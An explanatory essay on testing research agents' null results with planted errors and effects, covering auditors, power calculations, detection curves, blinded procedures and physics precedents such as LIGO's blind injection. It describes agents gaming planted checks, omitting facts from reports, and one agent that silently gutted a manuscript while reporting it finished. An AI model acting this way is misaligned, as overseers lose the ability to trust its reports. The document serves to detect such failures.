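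Errors of omission seem to be the hardest to detect. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by changing the text and some by deleting parts of it. The models found almost every error in the first set, so Litvak made the errors subtler. On the final set, the best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 errors, the worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that no system found were all deletions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system pointed out that it was missing.

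Combining different systems helped much more than repeating one. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, while pooling the general-purpose models raised the total from 71 to 91. Pooling also combines the false alarms, which Litvak did not count. The systems that found more planted errors generally made more comments. GPT-5.5 was an exception. With extended reasoning, it made 512 comments and found 71 errors, and without extended reasoning, it made 704 comments and found 66.

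Omissions in a report can easily hide a false null. The report may leave out that half the runs crashed, or that the agent never confirmed the filter was on. To test whether a checker notices such omissions, the person can delete a sentence with this kind of information from a report and see whether the checker asks for it.

### Access to the agent's records

A checker does far better when it can compare the report with the agent's records. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) describe in *DiscoveryAgent* a research agent that stores every query, result and version of its code in a structured record. They took 50 claims from its final report on classifying variable stars and altered 25 of them to make the results look better than they were. An AI auditor with access to the records then tried to identify the altered claims. They repeated this with five different choices of claims, and did the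 same with two other research agents whose records were less well organised.

Reading a report is a very weak check on whether its numbers are true. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.965 when DiscoveryAgent's records were available and 0.268 with only the report. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.667, so the auditor must have missed most of the altered claims when it had only the report.

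Even with the records, auditors could miss an error if they did not find the right part. One altered report gave 58.7% as the share of the data covered by a certain kind of measurement, when the true figure was 44.3%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the summary they read did not contain the figure and just pointed to another file. A different report contained another error of omission. Queen and colleagues had deleted a warning that the agent had used the same data to choose and evaluate its model. All three auditors missed the deletion, even though the evidence was in the records.

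Human reviewers also found more planted errors when they had the agent's records and an AI auditor to question. Eight people each had an hour to find the errors in a paper written from the agent's work, with access to the code. The four who had nothing else found an average of 0.25 planted errors each, while the four who also had the records and the auditor found 3.5. The groups were tiny, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the auditor and how much from the records.

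All the altered claims in the first experiment exaggerated a result, whereas a false null understates one. A person checking for false nulls should also plant understatements, for example by changing a 3-point gain in the results to "no difference" in the report. The test also measures only whether the report agrees with the records. If the filter never removed a document, both may show that accuracy did not change, and the auditor will find nothing to correct. Planting a bug in the code before the agent runs the experiment tests whether the auditor can find that kind of fault without a contradiction between the report and the records.

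It also matters whether a checker recalculates a number or only reads it. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes SKEPTHICAL, a system that runs a calculation or another fixed tool for every claim it checks and detects 80% of numerical errors. A leading language model can match that rate in a single reading, but nobody can see how it judged a particular equation or rely on it to give the same answer again. Claude Code had the same tools but used them on only some of the papers' errors. Planting an error in a table of results is a quick way to test whether the agent's checker does the arithmetic, provided someone looks for the calculation in the log.

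### Planted errors and real ones

Detection rates for planted errors carry over to real errors only if the two are about equally hard to find, as Mills's estimate assumes. Litvak calls this the most important limitation of the psychology test, because nobody knows how common each kind of error is in real papers. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tested AI verifiers on mathematics papers with errors that the papers' own authors had later corrected. Even with eight attempts per paper, the verifiers missed roughly 40% of these errors, compared with 1% missed in the CRED benchmark. The two tests used different models and covered different subjects, so the gap does not measure how much easier planted errors are to find. It does show that a checker with near-perfect results on one set of errors still needs testing on the kind that could have caused the null result.

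False alarms on real papers vary just as much. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), experts examined 316 possible mistakes that a GPT-5 checker had flagged in published AI papers and confirmed 263 of them (83%). The checker looked only for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and calculations. Whether evidence supports a conclusion is harder to judge. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) discusses an analysis with Claude Opus 5.5 that listed 872 "major errors" in astrophysics papers. An astrophysicist checked a few of the papers he knew and found that some of the supposed errors were the AI's mistakes. For example, one paper's evidence did support its claim that simulations match observations, although he thought the wording generous. A few hand-picked cases can't establish an error rate for the whole list, but they show why a checker's objection to an agent's null result needs as much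 scrutiny as the result itself.

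## Choosing the size and number of plants, and calculating what the null rules out

A standard formula estimates the smallest effect an experiment can detect. It assumes that every part of the pipeline works, and planted effects test that assumption.

Suppose a research agent is testing whether a change to a model's fine-tuning data affects how often the model refuses requests. It fine-tunes one model on the old data and one on the new data, then gives each a separate random sample of 1,000 prompts. Both models refuse 20% of their prompts, and the agent reports that the new data did not change the refusal rate.

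### The smallest effect the experiment could detect

A refusal rate *p* measured on *n* prompts has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The variances of the two rates add up, and the square root of the sum is the standard error, the typical size of a difference that arises by chance:

standard error = √(2 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 1,000) = 0.018, or 1.8 points

A two-sided test at the 5% level reports a difference if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which is 3.5 points here. If the new data really changed the rate by 3.5 points, the measured change would exceed the threshold only half the time. To exceed it 80% of the time, the true change must be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

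smallest difference found with 80% power = (1.96 + 0.84) × 1.8 = 5.0 points

Power is the sensitivity that such a formula predicts. By the same calculation, the experiment would detect a 3-point change 39% of the time and a 6-point change 92% of the time. The chance of detection therefore rises gradually with the size of the change, with no sudden jump at the 5-point limit. *A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result* (2026) notes of its own limits that an effect could still have been observed even if power was below 80%.

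The formula depends on the design. If both models had been given the same 1,000 prompts, only the prompts that one model refused and the other answered would count toward the difference between them. If these made up 10% of the total, the standard error would fall to 1.0 point and the limit to 2.8 points. But a paired design needs enough of these disagreements. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing the fairness of language models, raised its refusal test from 30 to 50 pairs of prompts after a power calculation. Even so, detecting a three-to-one imbalance in refusals requires about 30 disagreements, or 60% of the 50 pairs.

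The limit also depends on the number of trained models, because two models trained on the same data with different random seeds will refuse at slightly different rates. If this variation has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, using one model per arm raises the limit from 5.0 to 7.8 points, and adding prompts cannot bring it below 5.9. *A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result*, which compares deepfake detectors, reports a smallest detectable effect of about 0.9 points based on the number of videos, but 1.5 to 1.7 points after allowing for having only three training runs per arm. Ding and colleagues found that agents' studies widely report results from single seeds as if they were representative.

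Now suppose the agent's script loaded the old model both times. The formula still gives 5.0 points, because it uses only the refusal rate and the number of prompts. But the new data can't affect the results, however large its effect on the new model, so the pipeline's true sensitivity is zero. The test would still report a difference about 5% of the time, but only because of chance differences between the two draws of prompts.

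To test for this fault, the person checking the null can fine-tune a model to refuse 30% of the prompts, confirm the rate with separate code, and save that model where the script should look for the new one. If the script reports 20% again, the null is worthless. Adding refusals to the recorded answers would not reveal the fault, because they would enter after it occurs.

Ruling out particular faults one by one is weaker evidence than running a positive control. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM* (2026) reports a null result and excludes two faults that could have caused it. It also reports that nobody ran a positive control, so the smallest effect the experiment could have detected was not measured.

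### Choosing the sizes and fitting a detection curve

The most important effect size to plant is the smallest that would change a decision. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends this rule for planning evaluations, since an experiment that can detect gains too small to act on wastes resources. In the refusal example, suppose the team would reject the new data if it changed the refusal rate by 5 points or more. The person should then plant a 5-point effect, along with several smaller and larger ones.

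Aircraft engineers have long measured detection by giving inspectors metal specimens with known cracks and plotting the share found against crack size. AFGROW's *Sample Size Requirements*, part of a handbook on damage in aircraft structures, recommends at least 60 cracks and at least twice as many sites without cracks when inspectors report only "found" or "not found". Ideally, inspectors would find 80% of the cracks between 10% and 90% of the time, because cracks that they always find or always miss add little information about the curve. For the refusal experiment, the formula puts the 10% to 90% range at roughly 1 to 6 points. A faulty pipeline may need larger effects to reach the same detection rates, so it makes sense to try a few plants of 2, 4, 8 and 16 points first and then add more in the range where detection is uncertain.

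Suppose the agent's code recognises refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't help with that". The person generates 20,000 answers from the original model and draws both arms of each trial from this pool. In one arm, the person replaces some helpful answers with refusals in varied wording, then runs the agent's unchanged code. Twenty trials at each of six sizes give these results:

| Planted rise in refusals | Trials in which the pipeline found it | Share found | Share the formula predicts |
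|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 2 of 20 | 10% | 20% |
| 4 points | 5 of 20 | 25% | 61% |
| 6 points | 10 of 20 | 50% | 92% |
| 8 points | 15 of 20 | 75% | 99% |
| 10 points | 18 of 20 | 90% | over 99% |
| 12 points | 20 of 20 | 100% | over 99% |

A detection curve smooths these counts and estimates the sensitivity at sizes in between. One of the two standard curves in AFGROW's *POD Analysis* is the log-odds curve, which for sensitivity *s* has the form

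ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)) = *a* + *b* × ln(size)

A program chooses the *a* and *b* that make the observed pattern of hits and misses most probable. For the counts above, *a* is −5.35 and *b* is 3.18. The curve reaches 80% sensitivity at 8.3 points, but given the uncertainty from 120 trials, the true figure could be as high as about 9.7 points (a one-sided 95% bound). At 5 points, the size that matters to the team, the curve gives a sensitivity of 44%, compared with the 80% calculated from the formula.

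The cause in this example is that the agent's code recognises only 60% of the planted refusals, so it measures a 5-point rise as a 3-point rise. Improving that code would fix this more efficiently than adding prompts. The person needs a new curve after the repair.

Plotting the raw share of plants found at each size is worthwhile before trusting a fitted curve, because the curve assumes that larger effects are easier to find. ASTM, which publishes technical standards, warns that detecting one size of flaw does not guarantee finding a larger one. For instance, an agent's code might discard any run with an implausibly high refusal rate, and so find medium effects but miss large ones. The fit also fails if every effect found is larger than every effect missed. In that case, the person needs more plants of the sizes in between.

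The person can also vary the size of a planted effect without editing any answers. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, asked language models which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories. They planted effects by resampling diary pairs with known answers so that the same answer was correct for a chosen share of the pairs, from 55% to 95%. For refusals, the person could label the pool of answers by hand and draw more of the refusals into one arm. The added refusals would then be in the model's own wording.

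Detection rates measured with planted effects can be much lower than a power calculation for the final test suggests. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) describes an audit that searches for kinds of question on which a language model makes more errors, then confirms the patterns on fresh data. When the experimenters planted a single pattern, the audit confirmed it in 80% of simulations only if the error rates differed by at least 36 points, or 46 points on one benchmark. The samples were small, and the search had to pick out the pattern before the final test could confirm it, a step that a power calculation for that test leaves out.

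Copies without a plant cannot reveal a loss of power. *Excess Separability* (2026) tests whether a language model saw a benchmark during training. Its method splits the reference data by a feature that the analyst chooses. When the experimenters replaced a good feature with a poor one, the method's power fell from 0.825 to 0.450, while its false-alarm rate stayed at or below 5%.

*Luxury resale volume and composition shifted during the COVID-19 tourism shock* (2026) sums up a curve in one number, the detectable effect, which it defines as the smallest planted size that a test finds in at least 80% of trials, provided the test can be calculated in at least 95% of them. One set of tests met this standard at a planted strength of 0.3, while another test of the same purchase records needed a strength of 1.0. The 95% condition matters for agents' code, which may crash on the data sets where the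 effect is strong.

### How many plants

If a pipeline has sensitivity *s*, it finds all of *n* independent plants with probability *s*ⁿ. When it does find all of them, the lower bound on its sensitivity is the value at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

lower bound = 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 20 of 20 this gives 86%, and for 59 of 59 it gives 95%. When the pipeline misses some plants, the Clopper-Pearson method gives the bound. It looks for the sensitivity at which finding *k* or more of the *n* plants would have a probability of 5%. In Python, the calculation takes one line:

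```python
from scipy.stats import beta
lower_bound = beta.ppf(0.05, k, n - k + 1)
```

| Plants found | Sensitivity is at least (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 55% |
| 10 of 10 | 74% |
| 18 of 20 | 72% |
| 19 of 20 | 78% |
| 20 of 20 | 86% |
| 29 of 29 | 90% |
| 59 of 61 | 90% |
| 59 of 59 | 95% |

These are one-sided bounds, because only a sensitivity lower than it appears would undermine the null. Each applies to plants of a single size.

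Even a very good pipeline will often fail a test that requires a perfect score. According to AFGROW, inspectors who find 97.6% of cracks of a given size have only about an even chance of finding 29 out of 29. If they miss one, they must find at least 17 more cracks without another miss to reach the same bound. The person should therefore fix the number of plants and the pass mark in advance, rather than adding plants until the pipeline passes.

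Each trial also needs a new plant. AFGROW warns against enlarging the sample by inspecting the same cracks again, since a crack that was easy to find the first time will be easy to find the second time. Similarly, running an agent's code 20 times on one planted file is close to a single trial. Drawing new answers for each run and editing different ones comes closer to 20 trials, although all the draws share the peculiarities of the pool.

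Even 59 independent successes apply only to the pipeline that produced them. When the agent writes a new pipeline for its next experiment, it may make a choice that greatly changes the result. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, agents estimated the trend in trading volume from the same records. The middle half of their estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points a year, and 95% of the variance was explained by whether they measured volume in dollars or in shares. Among agents that made the same choice, the middle half spanned at most 0.25 points. Detecting plants in a pipeline that measures volume in shares would therefore be almost no evidence that a pipeline using dollars would detect them.

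Reviewing the new pipeline does not remove the problem. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, even the analyses that an AI auditor accepted as valid sometimes disagreed about the direction of the effect.

Twenty successes in one pipeline count as only one success in one trial when predicting whether the agent's next pipeline will work, which gives a lower bound of 5%. To estimate how often the agent's pipelines work, someone has to start the agent afresh for each plant and let it write new code. Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) did this with OpenAI's Codex in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*. They replaced the outcome in real data sets with an artificial one, and set the other variables to explain 0%, 1% or 10% of its variance. The agent analysed each version 25 times from scratch, under small changes such as anonymous column names, and rated its answer from 0 ("no") to 100 ("yes").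 Its answers became more positive as the planted signal grew, except on two data sets where the question was about the opposite direction. These results describe a typical run of the agent, so checking a particular null still requires testing the pipeline that produced it.

### From sensitivity to the probability of a missed effect

Bayes' rule turns the sensitivity into the probability that a null is false. It also needs a prior, the probability of a real effect before the experiment, and the false-alarm rate:

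P(effect | null) = prior × (1 − sensitivity) / [prior × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − prior) × (1 − false-alarm rate)]

If the prior probability of an effect is 30% and the false-alarm rate is 5%, a null result from an experiment with a sensitivity of 0.5 lowers the probability of an effect to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.665), or 18%. With a sensitivity of 0.95, the probability falls to 0.015 / (0.015 + 0.665), or 2%. If the script measured the same model twice, it reports a difference 5% of the time whether or not there is an effect, so a null leaves the probability at 30%.

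The prior is a judgement, so it helps to repeat the calculation with a few values. The person should also run it with both the best estimate of the sensitivity and its lower bound. If all 20 plants were detected, the lower bound is 86%, which leaves a 6% chance of an effect after a null result.

A claim that a null rules out an effect has to specify the effect's size. Suppose the prior is 10% each for changes of 2, 5 and 10 points in the refusal rate and 70% for no change, and the pipeline performs as the formula predicts. After a null, the probability of a 10-point change is practically zero, and the probability of a 5-point change falls to about 3%. The probability of a 2-point change stays at about 10%, because the experiment would usually have missed it.

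The same calculation can account for faults that the plants did not test. Suppose the pipeline found 95% of the plants added to the recorded answers, but there is a 10% chance that an earlier fault, such as loading the wrong model, hides every real effect. The overall sensitivity is then 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86, and the probability of a missed effect is 6% instead of 2%. Testing more plants at the same late stage would barely change these figures, whereas planting a single altered model could remove most of the doubt. All these figures assume that the agent treats a plant like real work, and they need a further correction if it can recognise plants.

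### Power after the fact and equivalence tests

Some researchers respond to a null result by calculating their experiment's power to detect an effect of the size they observed. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, showed that this "observed power" adds no information beyond the p-value, which completely determines it. A result at the 5% threshold has an observed power of about 50%, and in ordinary tests observed power falls as the p-value rises.

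Observed power can rank null results in the wrong order. If the agent had measured refusal rates of 20% and 21%, the observed power would be 9%. With 20% and 23%, it would be just under 40%. The 3-point difference is a stronger hint that an effect exists, but anyone who finds a null more convincing when power is high would treat it as better evidence of no effect.

A planted effect avoids this circularity because whoever plants it chooses its size before seeing the result, then measures how often the pipeline finds it. Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) likewise cites warnings against extending the criticism of observed power to every power analysis done after data collection.

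Hoenig and Heisey's second criticism does apply to planted effects. The smallest detectable effect is not an upper limit on the true effect. If the agent had measured 20% and 23%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −0.5 to 6.5 points. The difference would not be significant, and by the formula the test would detect a 6-point effect 92% of the time. But the data would not rule out a 6-point effect, because 6 points is inside the interval. A calibrated null should therefore include the confidence interval, to show which effects fit the measurements, as well as the detection rates for the plants, to show whether the measurements would have responded to an effect at all.

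An equivalence test formalizes the argument from the interval. The researcher chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter, and then tests whether the true difference is smaller. The usual method is to run two one-sided tests, one against a difference below the lower margin and one against a difference above the upper margin. Both tests succeed at the 5% level exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies between the margins. In the refusal example, this interval runs from −2.9 to 2.9 points, so the data establish that the two models are equivalent within 5 points but not within 2.

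Small margins require a lot of data. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) calls a margin of 0.01 typical for answers on a scale from 0 to 1. For refusal rates, this is 1 percentage point. The agent would need nearly 8,700 prompts per arm to establish equivalence within that margin, even if the two measured rates were identical. The researcher should record the margin before the experiment, because it is tempting to widen it once the results are in.

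An equivalence test can't replace a plant. If the script mistakenly measures the same model twice, the test will usually find that model equivalent to itself and won't reveal the mistake. Plants can also be used to correct the interval for missed refusals. If the agent's code recognises only 60% of refusals, an interval of ±2.9 points in recognised refusals corresponds to about ±4.9 points in actual refusals, which is barely within the 5-point margin.

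### Three tests on the same planted effects

Sensitivity depends heavily on the statistical test, as an experiment in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (November 2026) shows. The paper presents TARE, a framework for judging whether a defence really protects an agent from attack. It uses a benchmark of 400 cases, each of which includes a malicious tool among the agent's ordinary ones. The order in which the benchmark lists the tools affects whether an attack succeeds, even though it has nothing to do with the defence.

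The experimenters ran an undefended agent based on Llama-3.1-8B twelve times, each time with its own random tool orders. For every trial, they assigned six of these runs at random to each arm. They then planted a defence by making a random set of cases fail in every run of one arm, and applied three tests:

- The **randomisation test** compares the difference between the arms' average success rates with the differences from all 924 ways of dividing the twelve runs.
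- **McNemar's test** compares one run from each arm, case by case.
- The **margin test** measures how much the results vary within each arm, assumes that all this variation could have worked against the effect, and reports only effects larger than that.

The table shows how often each test reported an effect in 2,000 trials per size.

| Planted fall in attack success | Randomisation test | McNemar's test | Margin test |
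|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 point | 21.2% | 4.8% | 0% |
| 2 points | 74.5% | 12.8% | 0% |
| 3 points | 100% | 29.5% | 0% |
| 5 points | 100% | 69.2% | 0% |
| 10 points | 100% | 100% | 0% |

A null result would therefore be strong evidence against a 3-point effect if it came from the first test, weak evidence if it came from the second, and no evidence if it came from the third. The comparison is slightly uneven because the randomisation test used twelve runs and McNemar's test used two. With four runs per arm, the randomisation test found 65% of the 3-point effects.

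The margin test is deliberately cautious, to protect against someone choosing a tool order that favours the defence. When an effect fails the test, TARE reports it as "not attributable", which is different from "no effect". This caution means the test can miss large effects. One real defence, which repeats the user's task after every tool result, lowered the success rate of attacks on another agent by 18.5 and 16.0 points in two comparisons, but the margin was 21.0 points. On Llama-3.1-8B, a different test, fixed in advance, confirmed that this defence lowered the rate by 4.8 points, an effect that the margin test had also not attributed to the defence.

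The false-alarm rate can also differ from its nominal value. When the experimenters used single runs with the benchmark's original method of ordering tools, McNemar's test reported an effect in 22.3% of trials with nothing planted, and in 17.3% for an agent based on Mistral-Nemo. One random seed sets the order for all 400 cases, so the outcomes vary together, but the test treats them as independent. If a pipeline finds 30% of planted effects but also reports an effect 22% of the time with nothing planted, most of its detections are probably luck. The measured rates are only illustrative, since every trial reuses the same small pool of runs.

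All of these planted effects enter after the benchmark has recorded whether each attack succeeded, so they test only the statistics.

The benchmark's scoring has a fault, because it counts rejected requests as failed attacks. One defence puts markers around the user's task, and with Mistral-Nemo the software rejected up to 71 of the 400 requests that contained them. The attack success rate was therefore 30.0% with the defence and 30.5% without it, which looks like a null. Among the 320 cases that reached the model in every run, the rate rose from 30.3% without the defence to 35.6% with it. The margin test did not attribute this rise to the defence, so it may not be real, but plants added to the recorded outcomes could not have shown that the scoring was hiding it.

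### What plants cost

Late plants can save a lot of compute, as the security study shows. Each run of its benchmark takes between 0.5 and 2.4 GPU-hours, so the twelve runs took between 6 and 29 GPU-hours in total. The 2,000 trials at each plant size needed no further runs. Twelve new runs for every trial would have taken at least 12,000 GPU-hours per size.

For the refusal experiment, a sensible budget might be:

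| Where the plant enters | Cost of one plant | Number of plants | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of recognised refusals | A fraction of a second | 1,000 or more per size | The statistics |
| Recorded answers | Running the agent's refusal code again | 20 to 60 per size | Recognising refusals and the statistics |
| Trained model | A fine-tuning run and 1,000 new answers | 2 or 3 large ones | Loading the model and everything after it |
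| Training data | A fine-tuning run with the agent's own script | 1 or 2 large ones | Nearly the whole pipeline |

An effect can be planted in simulated data before the experiment begins. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) simulated its main statistics with and without a planted effect before measuring any model. The simulations checked whether each test rarely raised false alarms, found the planted effect and gave larger values for larger effects. They took almost no compute, and the planned design failed three of the six.

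Two or three early plants cannot establish high sensitivity, since detecting 3 of 3 gives a lower bound of only 37%. But they are very good at exposing total failures. A script that always loads the old model would have only about a 1 in 8,000 chance of reporting a difference in all three cases. Many early faults are total failures, because a setting either reaches the training script or does not.

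Early plants should be large, so that a miss points to a fault rather than bad luck. They also give a rough estimate of how much of an effect the experiment recovers. If a model is trained to refuse 10 percentage points more often and its measured refusal rate is 10 points higher, give or take about 4, the early stages are probably not losing half of the effect. Detecting a smaller loss would take more prompts or more trained models.

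## Keeping the plants hidden and out of the final results

A check can mislead even when the plants have the right sizes and numbers. Suppose the code in the refusal experiment misses a third of the planted refusals because of their wording. If the agent sees the ones it missed, it can add their phrases to the code's list. The code will then find every plant without getting better at recognising other refusals. Someone may also forget to remove the planted answers, and the final report will then describe a rise in refusals that came from those answers. Doing the steps in a fixed order guards against both mistakes.

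### The order of a blinded check

1. Write a record of every plant: which files and rows it changes, how large it is and what will count as finding it. Seal the record, and keep it where neither the agent nor anyone working on the analysis can read it.
2. Freeze the pipeline. This covers the code, the exclusion rules and the package versions. If the agent also interprets the output, it covers the model version, the instructions and any notes the agent has kept from earlier sessions.
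3. Run the frozen pipeline on the planted and unplanted copies in random order, and save every conclusion.
4. Open the record and count the hits, misses and false alarms.
5. Remove the planted material, or confirm that it never touched the real data.
6. Run the frozen pipeline on the real data and release the result.

If the agent reported a null result before the planted test, it has already run the real analysis. The pipeline to freeze is then the exact version that produced the null, and the last step is only to release or withdraw the result.

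A cryptographic hash is a good way to seal the record. The function SHA-256 turns any file into a string of 64 characters, and changing one letter of the file gives a completely different string. The person sends the string to a colleague before the check and keeps the file private. Afterwards, the colleague can recompute the string from the file to confirm that nobody has edited the record.

```python
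import hashlib, json, secrets

record = {
    "file": "k7f2.csv",
    "change": "end times 60 s earlier on average, group B",
    "found_if": "report states a saving for group B",
    "random": secrets.token_hex(32),
}
text = json.dumps(record, sort_keys=True)
open("/private/record.json", "w").write(text)
print(hashlib.sha256(text.encode()).hexdigest())
```

Records of plants are short and predictable, so without the random entry, anyone could hash a few thousand likely descriptions until one matched. A hash also doesn't stop a person from hashing five records and revealing only the most flattering one, so the colleague should keep count of the hashes.

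If the agent repairs the pipeline after a failed check, the repaired version needs new plants and a new sealed record, and the report should give the number of rounds.

A plant in real data has to be removed from the raw files, not just the final table, because the pipeline may have already used the planted rows to calculate an average or an outlier limit. A hash of the raw data, taken before planting, shows whether the cleaned files are identical to the originals. The pipeline should then run again in an empty folder, so that it can't load an intermediate file left over from the check.

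### A separate copy or the live data

Planting effects in a separate copy is safer because it keeps them out of the real data. The main risk is that the copy differs from the real experiment. It may come from an older version of the data, or the agent may run it on another machine, where a setting that failed the first time works. A copy made after the experiment also can't show whether the instruments or data collection were working during it.

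A planted effect in the live data, like the spike-ins in RNA sequencing, tests the same run that produces the result. But it may end up in the findings, or someone may act on it before the plant is revealed. It can also hide a real effect in the same records. And once people know that the data can contain planted effects, they may dismiss a real discovery as one of them.

For most agents' experiments, planting the effect in a copy of the data is enough, since copying files takes almost no effort. Planting it in the live data is worth the risk when the aim is to test whether a whole organisation would respond properly, or when the data arrive continuously and nobody can repeat the run. Physicists have used live planting for both reasons.

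### The Big Dog

In 2010 nobody had directly detected a gravitational wave, a tiny distortion of space-time that spreads from events such as the merger of two black holes. The LIGO collaboration had detectors in Louisiana and Washington State, and the Virgo collaboration had one in Italy. According to LIGO, the analysts had agreed that a few chosen members could secretly add signals to the data from their 2009–10 run. There might be several signals or none. The details went into a sealed envelope.

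On 16 September 2010 a strong signal appeared in both LIGO detectors and a weaker one in Virgo. An automatic text message woke the analyst on alert duty at 2:40 a.m., as he recalls in Nautilus' *The Astrophysicists Who Faked It*. The scientists knew that the signal might be fake but treated it as real. They placed its source roughly in the constellation Canis Major, which gave the event its nickname, the Big Dog. Robotic telescopes in the southern hemisphere and the Swift space telescope photographed that part of the sky and found no afterglow.

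Over the following months, several teams looked for a fault in the instruments that could explain the signal, and found none. They calculated that noise would produce such a coincidence about once in 7,000 years. They drafted a paper announcing the first direct evidence of gravitational waves, and two more on the details. An independent committee reviewed the work, and the members voted unanimously that it was good enough to announce a detection. On 14 March 2011, they opened the envelope and learned that the signal had been planted.

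The analysts had concluded that two black holes had merged, but the envelope described a neutron star and a black hole, and the source was nowhere near Canis Major. Within hours they traced both discrepancies to the software that had made the plant, which used an outdated model of the signal and had reversed its sign in one detector. Once the analysts allowed for these bugs, they recovered the right values easily.

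The only errors that LIGO reports were in the plant itself. If an agent finds a plant but reports the wrong size or direction, the code that inserted the plant may likewise be at fault, so a second program should measure each plant before the check begins.

The exercise tested every step from the night-time alert to the vote, which planting a signal in a copy of the data could not have done. It showed little about sensitivity, because it contained only one signal, and a strong one. Hundreds of scientists worked for six months on a discovery that wasn't real, and the exercise also used time on other people's telescopes.

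Blind injections also caused confusion later. When the first real signal arrived in September 2015, one member immediately concluded that somebody had injected it. He recounts in LIGO's *New Territory* that he asked a colleague who might have done it, and when the colleague said no, he assumed the blind-injection team had run a test without warning. An agent that knows about live plants could make the same mistake and might drop the finding.

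GWOSC's *S6 Compact Binary Coalescence Hardware Injections* lists the times of six blind injections and injection tests, including the Big Dog, so anyone who downloads the 2009–10 data today can avoid the fake signals. Planted data that stay in an archive need a public label like this.

### Salt in dark-matter searches

The LZ experiment in South Dakota uses seven tonnes of liquid xenon to look for collisions with WIMPs, hypothetical particles that may make up dark matter. A real signal might consist of a handful of events, so a single decision about which events to discard could produce a false discovery or hide a real one. To keep analysts from making these decisions based on how they would affect the result, the team mixes fake events, called salt, into the data. Analysts then can't tell whether a particular event is real when they decide whether to keep it.

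The usual alternative to salting is to hide the part of the data where a signal would appear until the analysis is final. *Recommended conventions for reporting results from direct dark matter searches* (2021) notes that analysts then can't discover rare faults in the hidden part until it is too late to plan for them. Salting avoids this problem because analysts can look at all the data.

Aalbers, Akerib and colleagues (2024), in *Dark Matter Search Results from 4.2 Tonne-Years of Exposure*, describe LZ's procedure for 220 days of data. Software injected eight fake signals, which it built from calibration measurements that the team had set aside. It chose their rate and energies at random within limits and kept both hidden. The analysis discarded one fake, in line with the share of real signals that the team expected to lose. The team identified and removed the other seven only after fixing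 its selection rules and statistical models. This left 1,220 events, against about 1,210 expected from known sources, and the best estimate of the number of WIMPs was zero.

Such a small amount of salt is a weak positive control. Finding 7 of 8 gives a lower bound of only 53% on the sensitivity, even if all eight were equally easy to find. LZ instead measures its detection rate with calibration sources. An agent's experiment likewise needs many plants to measure its detection rate, as well as a few hidden ones.

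Removing the salt can expose problems. LZ's predecessor, LUX, gave the times of its fakes to someone outside the collaboration. *Results from a search for dark matter in the complete LUX exposure* (Akerib, Alsum and colleagues, 2016) reports that the team noticed two kinds of faulty event after the salt was removed. In one kind, a single sensor had received about 80% of the first flash of light, a pattern that a collision in the liquid could not produce. The other kind came from the gas above the liquid. The fakes may have made these events easier to overlook, since any strange event could have been salt.

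The LUX team added two rules to exclude such events after opening the record of plants, when the analysis should already have been fixed. Akerib and colleagues openly defend the change on the grounds that they set the rules using only calibration data and that the rules keep more than 99% of genuine signals. The same standard is reasonable for an agent's experiment. If someone changes the analysis after opening the record, the report should say so and give the result with and without the change, and new plants should test the changed version.

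CDMSlite, another dark-matter search, numbers its events consecutively, so the team added its salt by replacing real events instead of inserting new ones. According to *Search for Low-Mass Dark Matter with CDMSlite Using a Profile Likelihood Fit* (2018), the team changed only the recorded waveforms of 393 events, left the timestamps and other labels alone, and restored the original events before the final calculation. Replacing existing rows also works for an agent's data, where 200 extra rows at the end of a table would be obvious.

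A record of when salting was switched on can settle later doubts about whether an event was planted. *LZ sees surprising result in search for dark matter* (SLAC, 2026) reports that in September 2026 LZ announced a single event that its scientists have great difficulty explaining by known backgrounds. The detector recorded the event on 16 June 2023, according to *Has LZ seen a WIMP?* (telescoper, 2026). Slides by Cottle (2025) give 3 July as the start of salting in that run, so the event is too early to be salt.

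### A study that tested its agents' scripts first

Researchers who use agents have begun to adopt part of this procedure. In an October 2026 study, Shin and colleagues examined a distilled decider, a small model trained to imitate a scripted player of a shooting game. The model aims worse than the script in real time, and they asked whether its decisions come too late or are simply worse. Agents based on Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 and on GPT-6 Sol and Astra helped design the experiments, wrote the code, monitored the runs and drafted the analyses.

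Before each preregistered experiment, the researchers fixed a written plan with numerical criteria for success and recorded hashes of the plan, the code and the model's weights. Each analysis script had to pass a self-test on artificial data, some with an effect and some without, before it read any results. Separate ranges of random seeds kept games used for design or training out of the evaluation. Finally, a program checked every number in the paper against the logged games.

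The checks caught several errors. One statistic measured how often the decider chose the same action as the scripted player. A pilot on two games put agreement at 69.7%, but that figure included moments when the player had run out of bullets and the choice no longer affected accuracy. Without those moments, and over 60 games, agreement was 88.8%. An agent asked to typeset the manuscript cut it from 7,545 words to about 1,100 and reported that it had finished. Another agent dropped most of the citations from a draft. Counts of words, pages and citations exposed both errors.

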